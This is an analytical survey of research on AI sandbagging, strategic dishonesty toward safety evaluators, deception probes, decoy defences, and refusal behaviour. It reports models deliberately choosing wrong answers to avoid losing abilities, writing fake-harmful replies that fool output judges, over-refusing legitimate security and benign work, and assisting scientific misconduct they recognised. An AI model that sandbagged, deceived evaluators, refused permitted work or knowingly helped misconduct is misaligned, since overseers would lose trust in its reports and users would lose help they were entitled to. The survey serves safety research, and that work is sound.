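Multiple-choice questions make deliberate error easier because they supply the wrong answers. They also provide a way to detect it. With ten options, a model that guesses at random scores 10%. A model that can answer 60% of the questions correctly, but deliberately gets those wrong and guesses on the rest, scores 4% (0.4 × 10%). A score well below chance is therefore evidence that the model is avoiding answers it could have given correctly.

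Small models told to underperform do not seem to do so by avoiding the right answer. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models given this instruction on ten-option questions favoured certain positions in the list instead. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot study of sandbagging (doing badly on a test on purpose) in which none of 12 sets of results fell significantly below chance. Llama-3-8B, for instance, followed the instruction to do badly by choosing option E or F in 58% of its answers, which requires no knowledge of the right answers.

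Other models can give a wrong answer on purpose, so the claim that language models cannot do this is too strong. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had to choose the sum of 385 and 898 in a setting where correct answers would supposedly cost it its arithmetic abilities. It worked out 1283 in its written reasoning, noted that this was option D, and then chose 1265. That task only required picking a wrong answer from a list. In programming tasks, where the model had to write the wrong answer itself, the same study found cases in which a model's reasoning announced a plan to fail but the code it submitted was correct. These cases resemble the 5/6 example in that the label did not match the content.

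A wrong answer alone does not show which kind of error occurred. *Propensities Please* (2026) therefore counts a question as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and a second model, after reading the full transcript and the reasoning, finds that the first model submitted it deliberately. GPT-4o-mini's answer of 1265 would count under that rule, but Llama-3-8B's run of Es and Fs probably would not, since there is no reasoning to read.

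### Correcting a source that should stay wrong

A model can also give a true statement where the task calls for a false one, even if no one has asked it to say something false. If a pupil writes that Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period, a teacher who asks for a summary of the essay needs to see that mistake. A summary that calls Confucius Chinese misreports the essay, even though he was Chinese. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Harmful Factuality*. In *FaithBench* (2024), an earlier test of summaries, a summary that calls water odourless likewise counts as an error if the original passage states that water has a smell.

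Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names in them with similar but wrong ones, such as Bohr for Einstein. They found substitutes both by adding random noise to a name's numerical representation and taking the nearest word, and by asking a language model. Eight models then summarised or rephrased the texts, or answered questions about them. The researchers counted a reply as harmful factuality if it contained the original name and not the wrong one.

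In summaries, GPT-4o restored the original name in just over 5% of cases, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about half as often. Similarly, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model restored names at about twice the rate of the 1-billion one. The name's position in the text mattered more than model size. GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the names in the first quarter of a text but only 1% of those in the last quarter. This may be because Wikipedia articles usually open with their best-known facts. Summaries also leave out many names, so the rate among summaries that mention the person would be higher than 5%. Newer models may behave differently.

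These results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, who found that stronger models leaked less. The instructions may explain the difference. Xu's models were given a detailed description of what the pupil did and did not know, while Li's were only asked to summarise. That request leaves open whether to keep mistakes, and a model with more knowledge will detect more of them. When Li and colleagues told the models to use only the given text, the rate roughly halved, and for GPT-4.1 it fell from over 5% to below 2.5%. So more knowledge seems to make a model more likely to correct mistakes, and skill at following instructions seems to reduce this only when the model is instructed not to correct them.

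### Useless answers that look harmful

In the reverse case, a model responds to a harmful request with an answer that looks dangerous but is wrong or useless. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models tend to do this instead of refusing, and named the behaviour strategic dishonesty.

In their main experiment, a model must choose whether to give up honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness. Developers want all three, but a harmful request makes that impossible. Refusing is unhelpful, complying is harmful, and pretending to comply is dishonest. According to Papernotes' summary of the same title, the researchers explained this conflict in the model's instructions, with an example of each option and balanced arguments for all three. The model reasoned in a scratchpad, named its choice and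 then wrote its reply. Because the instructions listed the options, the model did not have to come up with the idea of lying, and the researchers could record which option it preferred separately from how well it carried that option out.

The researchers ran this test on more than 80 models with ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests. Many leading models responded dishonestly, but there was no predictable pattern. Grok-3 rarely did so, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. The researchers found that the differences were not explained by the type of post-training, reasoning before answering, or a general tendency to lie. Capability accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the preference for lying across 41 models, and this correlation of 0.21 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

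A forced choice does not measure how often a model lies when nobody has suggested lying. Other work suggests that similar answers can arise as a side effect of safety training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to avoid harmful replies by penalising the internal activity associated with them. The trained models hardly ever refused outright (at most 1% of replies in the selected versions that kept updating the detector). Instead, they changed the subject, produced garbled text, or showed what the study calls pseudo-compliance, where the reply appears to fulfil the request but contains no usable instructions. The models were not trained to deceive, but the training left them free to avoid helping in ways other than refusal.

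Capability mattered much more for how convincing the false answers were. In a second experiment, Panfilov and colleagues told models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. They removed any refusals and gave the rest to eight output judges. The answers fooled all eight, and those from more capable models did so more often. LlamaGuard did best, but according to Papernotes this was only because it also misses many answers that really are harmful. StrongReject and HarmScore were fooled even though they are meant to assess whether an answer is useful separately from whether the model answered.

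An output judge reads an answer but doesn't test it, so it can miss a flaw such as the wrong amount of yeast in a bread recipe. If it lacks the expertise to spot the flaw, it can only go on whether the answer is detailed, confident and on topic, and stronger models are better at producing text like that.

But the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo suggests another explanation for some of these cases. A model trying to write a flawed answer may write a correct one by mistake, in which case a judge is right to call it harmful. On dangerous subjects, it is hard to check which has happened. Panfilov and colleagues therefore also used EvilMath, a set of ordinary mathematics problems that *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) had reworded around harmful themes. A model may treat these problems as harmful, but their answers are easy to check. A companion set, UnicornMath, has the problems reworded around magical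 creatures to test whether an unfamiliar story alone causes mistakes.

### Detecting dishonesty inside the model

If the words of an answer do not give the deception away, the computation behind them might. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, make this case for AI systems in general, since a system's output can look harmless while its reasoning is not. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. For each of the n tokens in a reply, let h be the list of numbers that represents this activity at one layer of the model. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and averages over the reply:

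score = [(w · h₁ + b) + (w · h₂ + b) + … + (w · hₙ + b)] / n

A high score suggests dishonesty. Panfilov and colleagues found the weights w using pairs of examples in which a model stated the same fact, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to be dishonest.

Papernotes reports that, for three models with about 32 billion parameters each, the probe flagged at least 99.6% of fake answers to ClearHarm requests and between 0.5% and 4.8% of replies to ordinary requests. This comparison is easy because the two groups differ in subject as well as in honesty. The mathematics problems are a stricter test because the probe has to separate right answers from deliberately wrong ones on the same kind of question. Its F1 score there, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.75 for large models, but the method failed on small ones. In one comparison,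 the average was only 0.49, close to the 0.47 that GPT-5 scored by reading the models' written reasoning.

The researchers also changed the model's activity along the direction that the probe had found. Without this change, the model gave deliberately wrong answers to about 52% of the EvilMath problems in question. Pushing the activity one way raised this to 96%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 5%. The probe has therefore probably found part of what produces the false answers, not just something that tends to accompany them.

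However, a probe that detects dishonesty can flag a true answer if the model meant it to be false. When GPT-3.5-turbo offered 5/6 as a wrong answer to a sum, such a probe might well have flagged it, even though it was correct. A developer who treated every flagged answer as harmless could therefore miss answers that are true and harmful. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers do not have for most leading commercial models. Panfilov and colleagues tested it only in English.

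### Decoy answers as a defence

Some researchers want to use false answers deliberately. Network security has long used honeypots, fake systems that waste an intruder's time while the defenders study the intruder's methods, as *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020) explains. The equivalent for a chat model is a decoy answer, meant mainly for automated attacks in which a program keeps revising a request until an output judge scores the reply as harmful. Because the judge scores a convincing decoy as harmful, the program stops instead of trying again as it would after a refusal, and the attacker gets nothing useful.

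Panfilov and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-32B, using instructions that made the model produce decoys. An automated attack converged on inputs that an output judge scored as successes, but the probe classified 96% of the resulting answers as fake.

*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a more elaborate system, ProAct. A monitoring model first checks whether the chat model has refused. If it has, another component writes a decoy, a reply that is on topic and sounds like a successful jailbreak but has harmless content. Decoys are sent only after a refusal because sending them to everyone would disrupt normal use. Some are in Morse code or another encoding, which makes them seem to hide something. A third component, the surrogate evaluator, stands in for the attacker's judge and decides whether the decoy appears to contain detailed, harmful information.

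The evaluator in this last step checks whether a decoy is convincing, and a real answer would be. If the component that writes decoys gave a true answer while trying to give a false one, as GPT-3.5-turbo did with fractions, the evaluator would be likely to approve it. This problem can arise with subtly wrong instructions, because the component has to start from the true answer to write them, but not with harmless text in Morse code.

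The obvious objection to decoys is that they are lies. People rely on chat models because they cannot check every answer themselves, and if some answers about medicines or computer security are decoys, honest users have a reason to doubt the rest. Defenders can reasonably reply that an attacker has no right to a true answer, just as a burglar has no right to know when a family will be away, but honest users still cannot tell which answers to trust.

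Training a model to give false answers might also make it lie in other situations. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment, meaning behaviour that their developers did not want. Panfilov and colleagues warn of the same danger with honeypots. However, a LessWrong post, *models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, describes training some mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. This usually had almost the same effects as training on true reasoning, and even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew led to only a little unrelated dishonesty. Larger deployed models may behave differently, so it would be unwise to rely on this result. A developer can reduce the risk by having a separate component write the decoys from instructions and examples, as ProAct does, which avoids training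 the main model on falsehoods.

Decoys can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. ProAct sends a decoy whenever the chat model refuses, even if the request was harmless, so it would send many decoys with a model that refuses suspiciously framed requests as often as Qwen3.5-27B. Detectors that read a model's internal activity also mistake harmless requests for harmful ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A mistaken decoy can do more harm than a mistaken refusal, because the user may act on the false answer instead of looking elsewhere.

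Suppose 1,000 people send requests that sound harmful, and 100 of them mean harm. A detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 30% of the others sends decoys to 370 people, of whom 270 are innocent. Let q be the share of flagged people who mean harm (here 100/370), D the benefit of misleading one of them instead of refusing, and M the harm of misleading an innocent person instead of refusing. Decoys are better than refusals only if

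q × D > (1 − q) × M

which in this example means that D must be more than 2.7 times M. The numbers are invented, but the two quantities are also connected in an awkward way. A decoy in gibberish does an innocent user little harm and soon stops fooling an attacker. A plausible set of wrong instructions fools both.

One reply is to wait for better evidence of intent before sending a decoy. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) presents Mantis, a defence against AI agents that break into computer networks. Mantis sets up a fake service with a deliberate flaw and strikes back only after an agent has exploited the flaw. This works well because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to break into a fake server. Chat models have no separate place for attackers, and asking a question is weaker evidence of intent than a break-in. Hundreds of rapid variations on one refused request might be nearly as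 strong evidence. A decoy sent only at that point would reach far fewer innocent people, but it would not stop an attacker who succeeds at an early attempt.

Finally, decoys make safety scores unreliable. If an output judge counts convincing nonsense as harmful, a model that gives out nothing dangerous can look worse than one that does, and a developer may spend months fixing the wrong model. Testers who know that a model uses decoys may also dismiss a real leak as another fake, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that honeypots can create a false sense of security. A company that adds decoys through a separate component can switch it off to test the underlying model, then test the whole system with experts who can tell whether the answers would work. It cannot switch off decoys that a model learned to produce in training, and outside testers would need the company to tell them that the decoys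 exist.

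## When wording changes a refusal and when it changes the request

A model that refuses a request but answers a reworded version may be inconsistent. But the rewording may have changed what the user is asking for, in which case a different reply can be correct. Refusal rates alone do not distinguish these cases, so researchers need a way to decide whether two wordings express the same request.

### A test for sameness

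Two requests are the same if a competent and fully cooperative helper, taking each at face value, would provide the same content in response. Differences in topic, tone or stated purpose matter only if they change that content.

| Pair of requests | What full answers would hand over | Same request? |
|---|---|---|
| Three plus two; three apples and two oranges | Five, both times | Yes |
| A bread recipe; the same recipe written as a letter from a grandmother | The same ingredients, quantities and steps | Yes |
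| A bread recipe; an explanation of why bread rises | Something to bake from; an account of yeast and gas | No |
| The right answer to 17 × 24; a wrong answer to it | 408; any other number | No |

The recipe and the explanation cover the same topic but give the reader different information. Someone who has read the explanation knows that yeast gives off gas but still doesn't know how much flour to buy.

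The grandmother's letter is a slightly awkward case because it also contains a greeting and perhaps some family news. Strict equality is more than the test needs. Let C(A) be the content of a full answer to request A. A model that refuses A but answers B has given away what it meant to withhold whenever

C(A) ⊆ C(B)

that is, whenever everything in the answer to A is also in the answer to B. A whole cookbook includes the bread recipe, so refusing the recipe while handing over the cookbook is inconsistent. Refusing the cookbook while handing over one recipe need not be.

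In the multiplication pair, the request for a wrong answer is a different request, so a model can treat it differently without making a mistake. The mistake would be to write 408. The test compares what two requests ask for and cannot be used to predict what a model will write.

Some details that look like framing are part of the request. Naming the audience changes what answer is needed, since an explanation of multiplication for a six-year-old would have little in common with one for a mathematics student. The test also does not determine who should get an answer. For example, a neighbour who feeds a family's cat and a burglar make the same request when they ask what day the family is coming home.

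### How much the framing matters

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) measured how much refusals depend on the subject of a request and how much on the wording around it. Every request was for a rhetorical deflection, a way of responding to a claim without engaging with it. Whataboutism points to somebody else's wrongdoing, an ad hominem attacks the person who made the claim, and a red herring changes the subject. These tricks can be used to mislead, but they are mild compared with the material in most refusal tests.

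Kanke chose 80 claims, 20 each of four kinds: true (Tokyo is the capital of Japan), widely accepted opinion, contested, and false (Lake Baikal is in Brazil). Kanke then used fifteen prompt templates in seven framings to request deflections of each claim. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 each received every combination of claim and template five times, and 23,990 of the 24,000 attempts produced valid replies. Two smaller models then scored each reply, given only its text and the claim.

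The claim itself made little difference to refusal. Averaged over models and framings, the refusal rate was 27.1% for true claims and 25.5% for false ones, and across all 80 claims it ranged from 19.3% to 30.3%. But changing the framing moved GPT-5.5 from never refusing to refusing every time.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 refused | GPT-5.5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
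| For a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| Examples for a debate coach's students | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Stated wish to manipulate an opponent | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| Free choice among the three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| No fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| No fallacy named, for a political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% |

DeepSeek and Grok are missing from the table because they refused at most 1.1% of requests under any framing. Their near-zero rates also shrink the averages. If two of four models never refuse, an 11-point spread in the four-model average corresponds to one of about 22 points in the average of the other two. That is still much smaller than the effect of framing, but not negligible.

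Claude's refusals did depend on the claim to some extent. It refused 54.3% of requests to deflect true claims and 38.7% of requests to deflect contested ones, and in eight replies it gave the claim's truth as its reason for refusing. Kanke calls this the reverse of what a content-sensitive filter would do, but that seems too harsh. Distracting people from a true claim can leave them worse informed, whereas they lose very little if they are distracted from the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

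The small spread is also limited as evidence. The claims differed in subject and in truth, but none was dangerous, and a red herring about Mount Everest is about as harmful as one about the Federal Reserve. Even a model that judged harm perfectly might therefore refuse all 80 at similar rates. The study shows that framing can outweigh topic, but not that models ignore topic. It also doesn't test whether models wrongly treat requests for false answers as harmless, because the falsehood here is in the claim that the user wants to deflect.

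By the sameness test, the plain, campaign and manipulation framings all make the same request, for a deflection of a stated kind, so the jump in GPT-5.5's refusal rate from 32.8% to 100% is a response to framing. Asking for a different fallacy changes the request, and this also had a large effect on refusals. In the plain framing, Claude refused 96.5% of requests for an ad hominem, but only 14.8% for whataboutism and 1.5% for a red herring. GPT-5.5 showed a similar gap. It may be reasonable for a model to be stricter about attacking a person than about changing the subject.

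The free-choice results make that explanation harder to accept. Claude mostly withheld ad hominems when asked for them, but it refused fewer than 1% of the free-choice requests. When it answered those, it produced ad hominems more often than either alternative, even though a harmless one was available, and usually added disclaimers that undercut the attack. Naming a fictional opponent as the target could have prompted the refusals of the ad hominem requests, but the free-choice requests named him too.

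### Labelled compliance

The debate-coach framing almost eliminated refusals, but the replies differed from those to other framings. Depending on the model, 89.2% to 99.1% of the debate-coach replies were what Kanke calls labelled compliance, in which the model names the fallacy it commits in the same reply. For example, a model might say it is giving an example of whataboutism and then give one. Benchmarks that record only whether a model refused would count this as plain compliance.

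Labelling was common outside that framing too. Over the whole study, Claude labelled 51.2% of its replies and produced a fallacy without a label or disclaimer only 0.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for DeepSeek. Some of this labelling probably repeats the wording of the request. When the prompt didn't name a fallacy, GPT-5.5's share of unmarked deflections rose from 9.1% to 48.9%.

A label's usefulness depends on who reads it. The label "this is whataboutism" above an example helps a student learn to recognise the trick, but a campaign worker can delete it and post the rest, so voters never see it. Under the sameness test, the labelled reply contains everything in the unlabelled one plus a line that is easy to remove. *DeflectBench* leaves to later work the question of whether labelled replies do less damage in practice.

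The study used models as judges, and nobody checked a sample of their scores by hand. The judges agreed on 98.9% of decisions about refusal, but on heavily disclaimed replies their kappa was only 0.45, so the refusal figures are more reliable than the finer categories. Their instructions counted any reply containing "I can't" or "I won't" as a refusal, which could include replies that object and then help. All the requests were single messages in English. The framings changed several things at once, including the role, the stated aim and the format, so the study cannot show which of them affected refusals.

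### Instructions and explanations

Another experiment kept the topic the same and changed what the request asked for. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Til Jordan classified requests by what a fully cooperative answer would provide. Operational content is anything that could be used to act on the world, such as a procedure (a bread recipe, for example), a script, a template or an analysis of a system's weaknesses. Jordan calls the rest inert, meaning an explanation or opinion that exists only as prose, such as an account of why bread rises.

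Jordan started from public test prompts that six models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered when given the same prompt repeatedly. None was plainly harmful. Two classifier models agreed that the prompt asked for operational content in 324 of the 400 prompt-model pairs. For 265 of these, Jordan had a checked rewrite that asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. Each model received each of its rewrites four times, and in 263 of the 265 cases it answered every time. In one of the other two cases the model refused once, and in the other a provider's filter blocked the request.

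The original prompts had drawn mixed responses, so some would have gone unrefused in four new attempts by luck. Jordan estimated from each prompt's own record that this would happen in about 29 of the 265 cases if rewriting made no difference. Even under a stricter count, which held disagreements between the judges against the rewrite, 257 passed, far more than luck would explain.

By the sameness test, the rewrites in these 263 cases ask for something different from the original requests, so the change of wording did not defeat the safeguards. A model that withholds a procedure but explains the science behind it may be doing what its developers want. In the earlier formula for expected harm (q × u × H), an explanation usually has a much smaller u than a procedure, because it does less to raise a wrongdoer's chance of success. Students, journalists and worried parents still get most of what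 they need from the explanation.

Whether it was correct in these cases is less certain. Many of the original prompts came from collections of harmless requests that look suspicious, so for those the right fix was to answer the original as well. The boundary between the two kinds of content is also not sharp. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 75.9% of the 399 pairings they sorted. An explanation can contain a procedure, since someone who learns exactly why a cheap lock fails has more or less learned how to open it. For a few subjects, sharing even the general idea can be harmful, a risk Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

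Jordan acknowledges that the experiment also lacks a control in which the same prompts are reworded but keep the operational deliverable, so some of the effect could come from fresh wording alone. A smaller test in the same paper keeps the deliverable fixed and varies only the beneficiary. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of requests when they were meant to benefit others and 76.5% when the same requests were meant to benefit the user, a difference well within chance. This test covers one small model and one kind of framing, so it doesn't contradict *DeflectBench*, but it shows that changing a request's stated purpose can leave the refusal rate nearly unchanged.

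Jordan's output judges also scored replies by the content they provided. By that rule, a labelled fallacy counts as compliance, and an explanation given instead of a recipe counts as a refusal, even if the user is happy with it.

### Security defenders who sound like attackers

Sensitivity to wording also causes refusals that protect nobody. People who defend computer networks have to discuss attacks, so their questions share vocabulary with attackers' questions. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live systems against professional intruders. Every request had a legitimate purpose, so in principle every refusal was an error.

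The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024. Together they refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused the most (19.5%) and Llama the least (6.6%). The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Refusal rates were highest for system hardening (making a machine harder to break into), at 43.8%, and for the analysis of malicious software, at 34.3%. The models refused no requests to analyse logs.

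Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. Requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for requests without such a statement. When Campbell and colleagues had a model remove these statements but keep the technical task, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

That rewriting test is the study's best evidence because it holds the task roughly constant. The vocabulary comparison does not, because it sorts real requests by keyword, and students who write "exploit" are often doing different work from students who don't. The study nevertheless describes the requests without attack words as equivalent in meaning. The published rates also imply that only about 5% of the conversations, or about 120, contained any of the eleven words. If so, the finding that attack words combined with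 a statement of authorisation led to a 50% refusal rate is based on about ten conversations.

The researchers' method of counting refusals is another problem. They searched the replies for stock phrases, and in a sample of 200 the search flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers found 35%. The phrases included warnings that something is "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file. The method may therefore have inflated the refusal rates most in the tasks that stand out. Campbell and colleagues treat their rates as upper bounds, which is fair for the overall rate, but an uneven error could also exaggerate the differences between tasks.

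One of the study's analyses went beyond keywords. A classifier that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning predicted refusals fairly well, with an AUC of 0.827, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used only the attack words and authorisation statements scored 0.572. The models apparently reacted to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones rather than to a list of forbidden words, so a defender who avoids the word "exploit" will not necessarily be refused less often.

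Complaints about refusals have continued with newer models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one security evaluation, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it may also refuse legitimate security work. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security group Talos, argues that such restrictions slow down the response to live attacks. In a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), security professionals complain that the same request can get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on another. Some have moved to open models that they can run themselves. The dual-use problem behind these complaints is real, but they come from people with an interest in looser limits, and none includes a refusal rate for legitimate work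 on current models.

### When framing should count

Campbell and colleagues want models to judge intent instead of vocabulary. But a model can only judge intent from what it has been told, and much of that is framing. This raises an objection to treating sensitivity to framing as a fault. A locksmith explaining a lock to an apprentice would be right to stop if the apprentice mentioned a plan to rob the neighbours, even though the request itself had not changed.

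The earlier formulas show when a change of framing should matter. Answering does more harm than good when

q / (1 − q) > b / (u × H)

where q / (1 − q) is the odds that the person asking will misuse the answer. In the example of the bicycle locks, one person in a thousand was a thief, so the odds were 1 to 999, and u × H was 50 euros. Suppose the answer is worth one euro to each honest cyclist. The model should then refuse once the odds pass 1 to 50. A framing multiplies the odds by

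L = P(framing | thief) / P(framing | honest cyclist)

so it has to be about twenty times as common among thieves as among honest cyclists before it justifies a refusal. Someone who writes that they want to steal a bicycle passes that mark easily, since honest cyclists hardly ever write such a thing.

Reassuring statements are much weaker evidence. A thief can claim to work in a bicycle shop just as a mechanic can, and once thieves learn that this works, L drifts towards one and the claim becomes almost useless as evidence. Framing should therefore count more readily against a request than in its favour. When H is enormous, no unsupported reassurance should be enough to justify an answer.

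By this standard, some of the *DeflectBench* results are reasonable. GPT-5.5 refused far more often when users said they wanted to manipulate someone. Its leniency towards debate coaches is also defensible, because coaches have a real use for examples and little harm follows if someone pretending to be a coach gets one. The same leniency would be a serious weakness if the request were for a dangerous procedure.

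Other results don't fit the defence at all. Claude refused 14.8% of plain requests for whataboutism, 9.0% when the user said the aim was manipulation, and 78.2% when the user mentioned a political campaign. A campaign may reach more people than a private debate, which could justify some extra caution, but an admitted wish to manipulate should not make a request safer. GPT-5.5 refused every campaign request that named a fallacy, including requests to deflect the claim that the capital of France is Madrid, which would probably be harmless whatever the purpose.

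Refusing only people who admit to a bad purpose will not stop those who hide it, so developers should not count such refusals as protection against people who word their requests carefully. Refusing still has some point, though. A shopkeeper might refuse to sell a crowbar to a man who has just described a burglary, even knowing the man can buy one down the road, because the shopkeeper doesn't want to be part of it. Volokh's exception for speech to a known criminal rests on a similar idea.

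Evidence suggests that models act on an estimate of the user's purpose. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) located an internal pattern that represents whether the user seems hostile or benign. Shifting that pattern towards benign cut refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Most requests were still refused, so the estimate is only one influence on the outcome.

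The extra refusals that Campbell and colleagues found for authorised work show how such an estimate can go wrong. People trying to get past safeguards often claim permission, so a model may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. That could be accurate for a while, but an attacker who notices can leave the claim out, as the rewriting test did, and get fewer refusals, while an honest defender who explains the situation gets more. Because anyone can add or omit the claim, it should carry little weight in either direction.

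Proof of identity is harder to fake than a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, relaxes the safeguards on some Claude models for security professionals who have proved their identity. Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and can get access only for defensive work. Organisations that test systems by attacking them must also document their competence, for example through certifications or earlier reports. Every level of access excludes requests with a stated malicious intent. The company thus accepts an admission of bad purpose at face value but asks for evidence of a good one, which is close to the asymmetry that the arithmetic suggests. The program does little for students or hobbyists who won't submit ID to ask one question, and Anthropic warns that even approved users may still have permitted work refused.

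A model can ask such people what they need before it decides whether to refuse. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews about mental health support in which both users and professionals wanted clarifying questions to come before a refusal. One clinician, considering a person who asks about obtaining an illegal drug, said she would want to know what the person wanted it for, because their landlord might accept the drug in place of rent. People can invent an answer to such a question as easily as any other claim, so a model shouldn't provide a dangerous procedure on the strength of that answer. But the answer can reveal that the person wanted something else, such as help with the rent, which a model can give without trusting them.

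## Recognising harm and refusing to help

A model that gives a harmful answer either did not recognise the harm or recognised it and helped anyway. Under the arithmetic ban, a model that answers "five" to the question about apples and oranges may not have recognised it as a sum, or may have recognised it as one and answered regardless.

A model may give a harmful answer because gaps in its safety training left the harm unrecognised, or because competing goals outweighed a harm it did recognise. These two failures roughly match the explanations that Wei and colleagues gave in 2023, and they need different remedies because their causes differ. Refusal rates don't show which failure occurred. Kanke found that refusals varied far more with framing than with the truth of a claim, but the framing could have hidden the harm or made the model more willing to help despite it.

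### Looking for signs of recognition

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that accept images as well as text, scores each reply on whether it shows awareness of the specific hazard and on whether it withholds help. It calls a refusal "blind" if it is generic and gives no sign of understanding why the request is unsafe. These refusals can make a degraded model look safe to a judge that scores only refusal. But a model may recognise a hazard without mentioning it, so this method will probably count some well-founded but curt refusals as blind.

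Another method is to question the model separately. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of assistant built into smart glasses, using 2,902 harmful requests paired with short videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. They recorded whether each model withheld usable help. They also asked it what the user wanted to do and whether this could cause harm, and if so, to whom, how and with what result. They counted a model as having understood a request if it named the right action and its answers about the harm scored at least three out of five.

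| Model | Understood and refused | Understood but helped | Refused without understanding | Helped without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1% | 35.6% | 7.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9% | 33.0% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 9.4% | 21.7% | 64.5% |

Qwen and VITA refused at similar rates (23.4% and 26.0%), but Qwen had understood most of the requests it refused, while VITA had understood fewer than half of those it refused. Across the nine models compared, the refusal rate was 50.2% for requests the model had understood and 24.4% for the rest. Understanding a request evidently makes a model more likely to refuse it, but the models still helped with about half of the harmful requests they understood.

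The "without understanding" columns cover more than one kind of failure. The requests were spoken, and VITA named the right action only 33.7% of the time, so it often misunderstood the request itself. Models were also worst at identifying harm to the wearer. Gemini understood 46.8% of those requests, compared with 84.4% of requests that endangered someone in view. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat a risk to oneself as a personal choice, in which case a model may have detected the danger without classifying it as harm.

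### Misconduct that models recognise and assist

The most detailed comparison of recognition and refusal concerns scientific misconduct, such as inventing data or leaving a known flaw out of a paper. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) is a test built from 270 research scenarios in machine learning, biomedicine and social science. Each scenario has four requests for help with misconduct, ranging from overt to covert, and one benign request about the same situation, making 1,350 requests in total. People wrote the benign request and the most overt and most covert ones, and Fable 5, an Anthropic model, wrote the two in between.

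Sixteen models refused 79.4% of the most overt requests and 28.3% of the most covert. Refusal rates didn't simply rise with the seriousness of the user's intent. Among the most overt requests, the models refused 90.5% of those from users who seemed naive, 76.2% of those involving explicit misconduct, and 71.6% of those from users looking for a shortcut.

In the later study, Meguimtsop and Acuna tested whether models help because they fail to recognise the misconduct. They asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether fulfilling each of the 1,350 requests would violate the standards of responsible research. In separate conversations, they gave the same models the requests themselves.

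The models recognised 92% of the misconduct requests as misconduct, including 91% of the most covert. But they refused only about a third of the most covert requests, compared with 85% of the most overt. When a model had recognised one of the most covert requests as misconduct, it still helped 66% of the time. Such replies made up about 60% of all replies to the most covert requests and about nine in ten of those that helped. Across all four versions of the requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of the misconduct it had recognised, and GPT-4o with 72.5%.

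The 91% recognition rate overstates how well the models distinguish misconduct from legitimate work, because they also labelled about one in four benign requests as misconduct. A model that called everything misconduct would score 100%, and asking about misconduct may itself encourage suspicion. If the models had refused everything they flagged, they would have refused about 25% of the benign requests instead of 2%. Some of the gap between recognition and refusal may therefore come from sensible reluctance to act on a weak suspicion. This reluctance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the models flagged the most covert misconduct more than three times as often as legitimate work.

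Meguimtsop and Acuna repeated the test with research principles in the instructions, and again after asking each model to list the relevant standards itself. Supplying the principles did not improve recognition of misconduct, and the models still flagged about a quarter of benign requests.

Meguimtsop and Acuna found that the models could usually identify the misconduct when asked, which is enough to reject simple ignorance as the main explanation. They caution, however, that a separate judgement does not show what a model represents internally while it is answering, so the results don't establish that a model was "aware" of the misconduct while helping with it.

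### Asking about an act instead of requesting it

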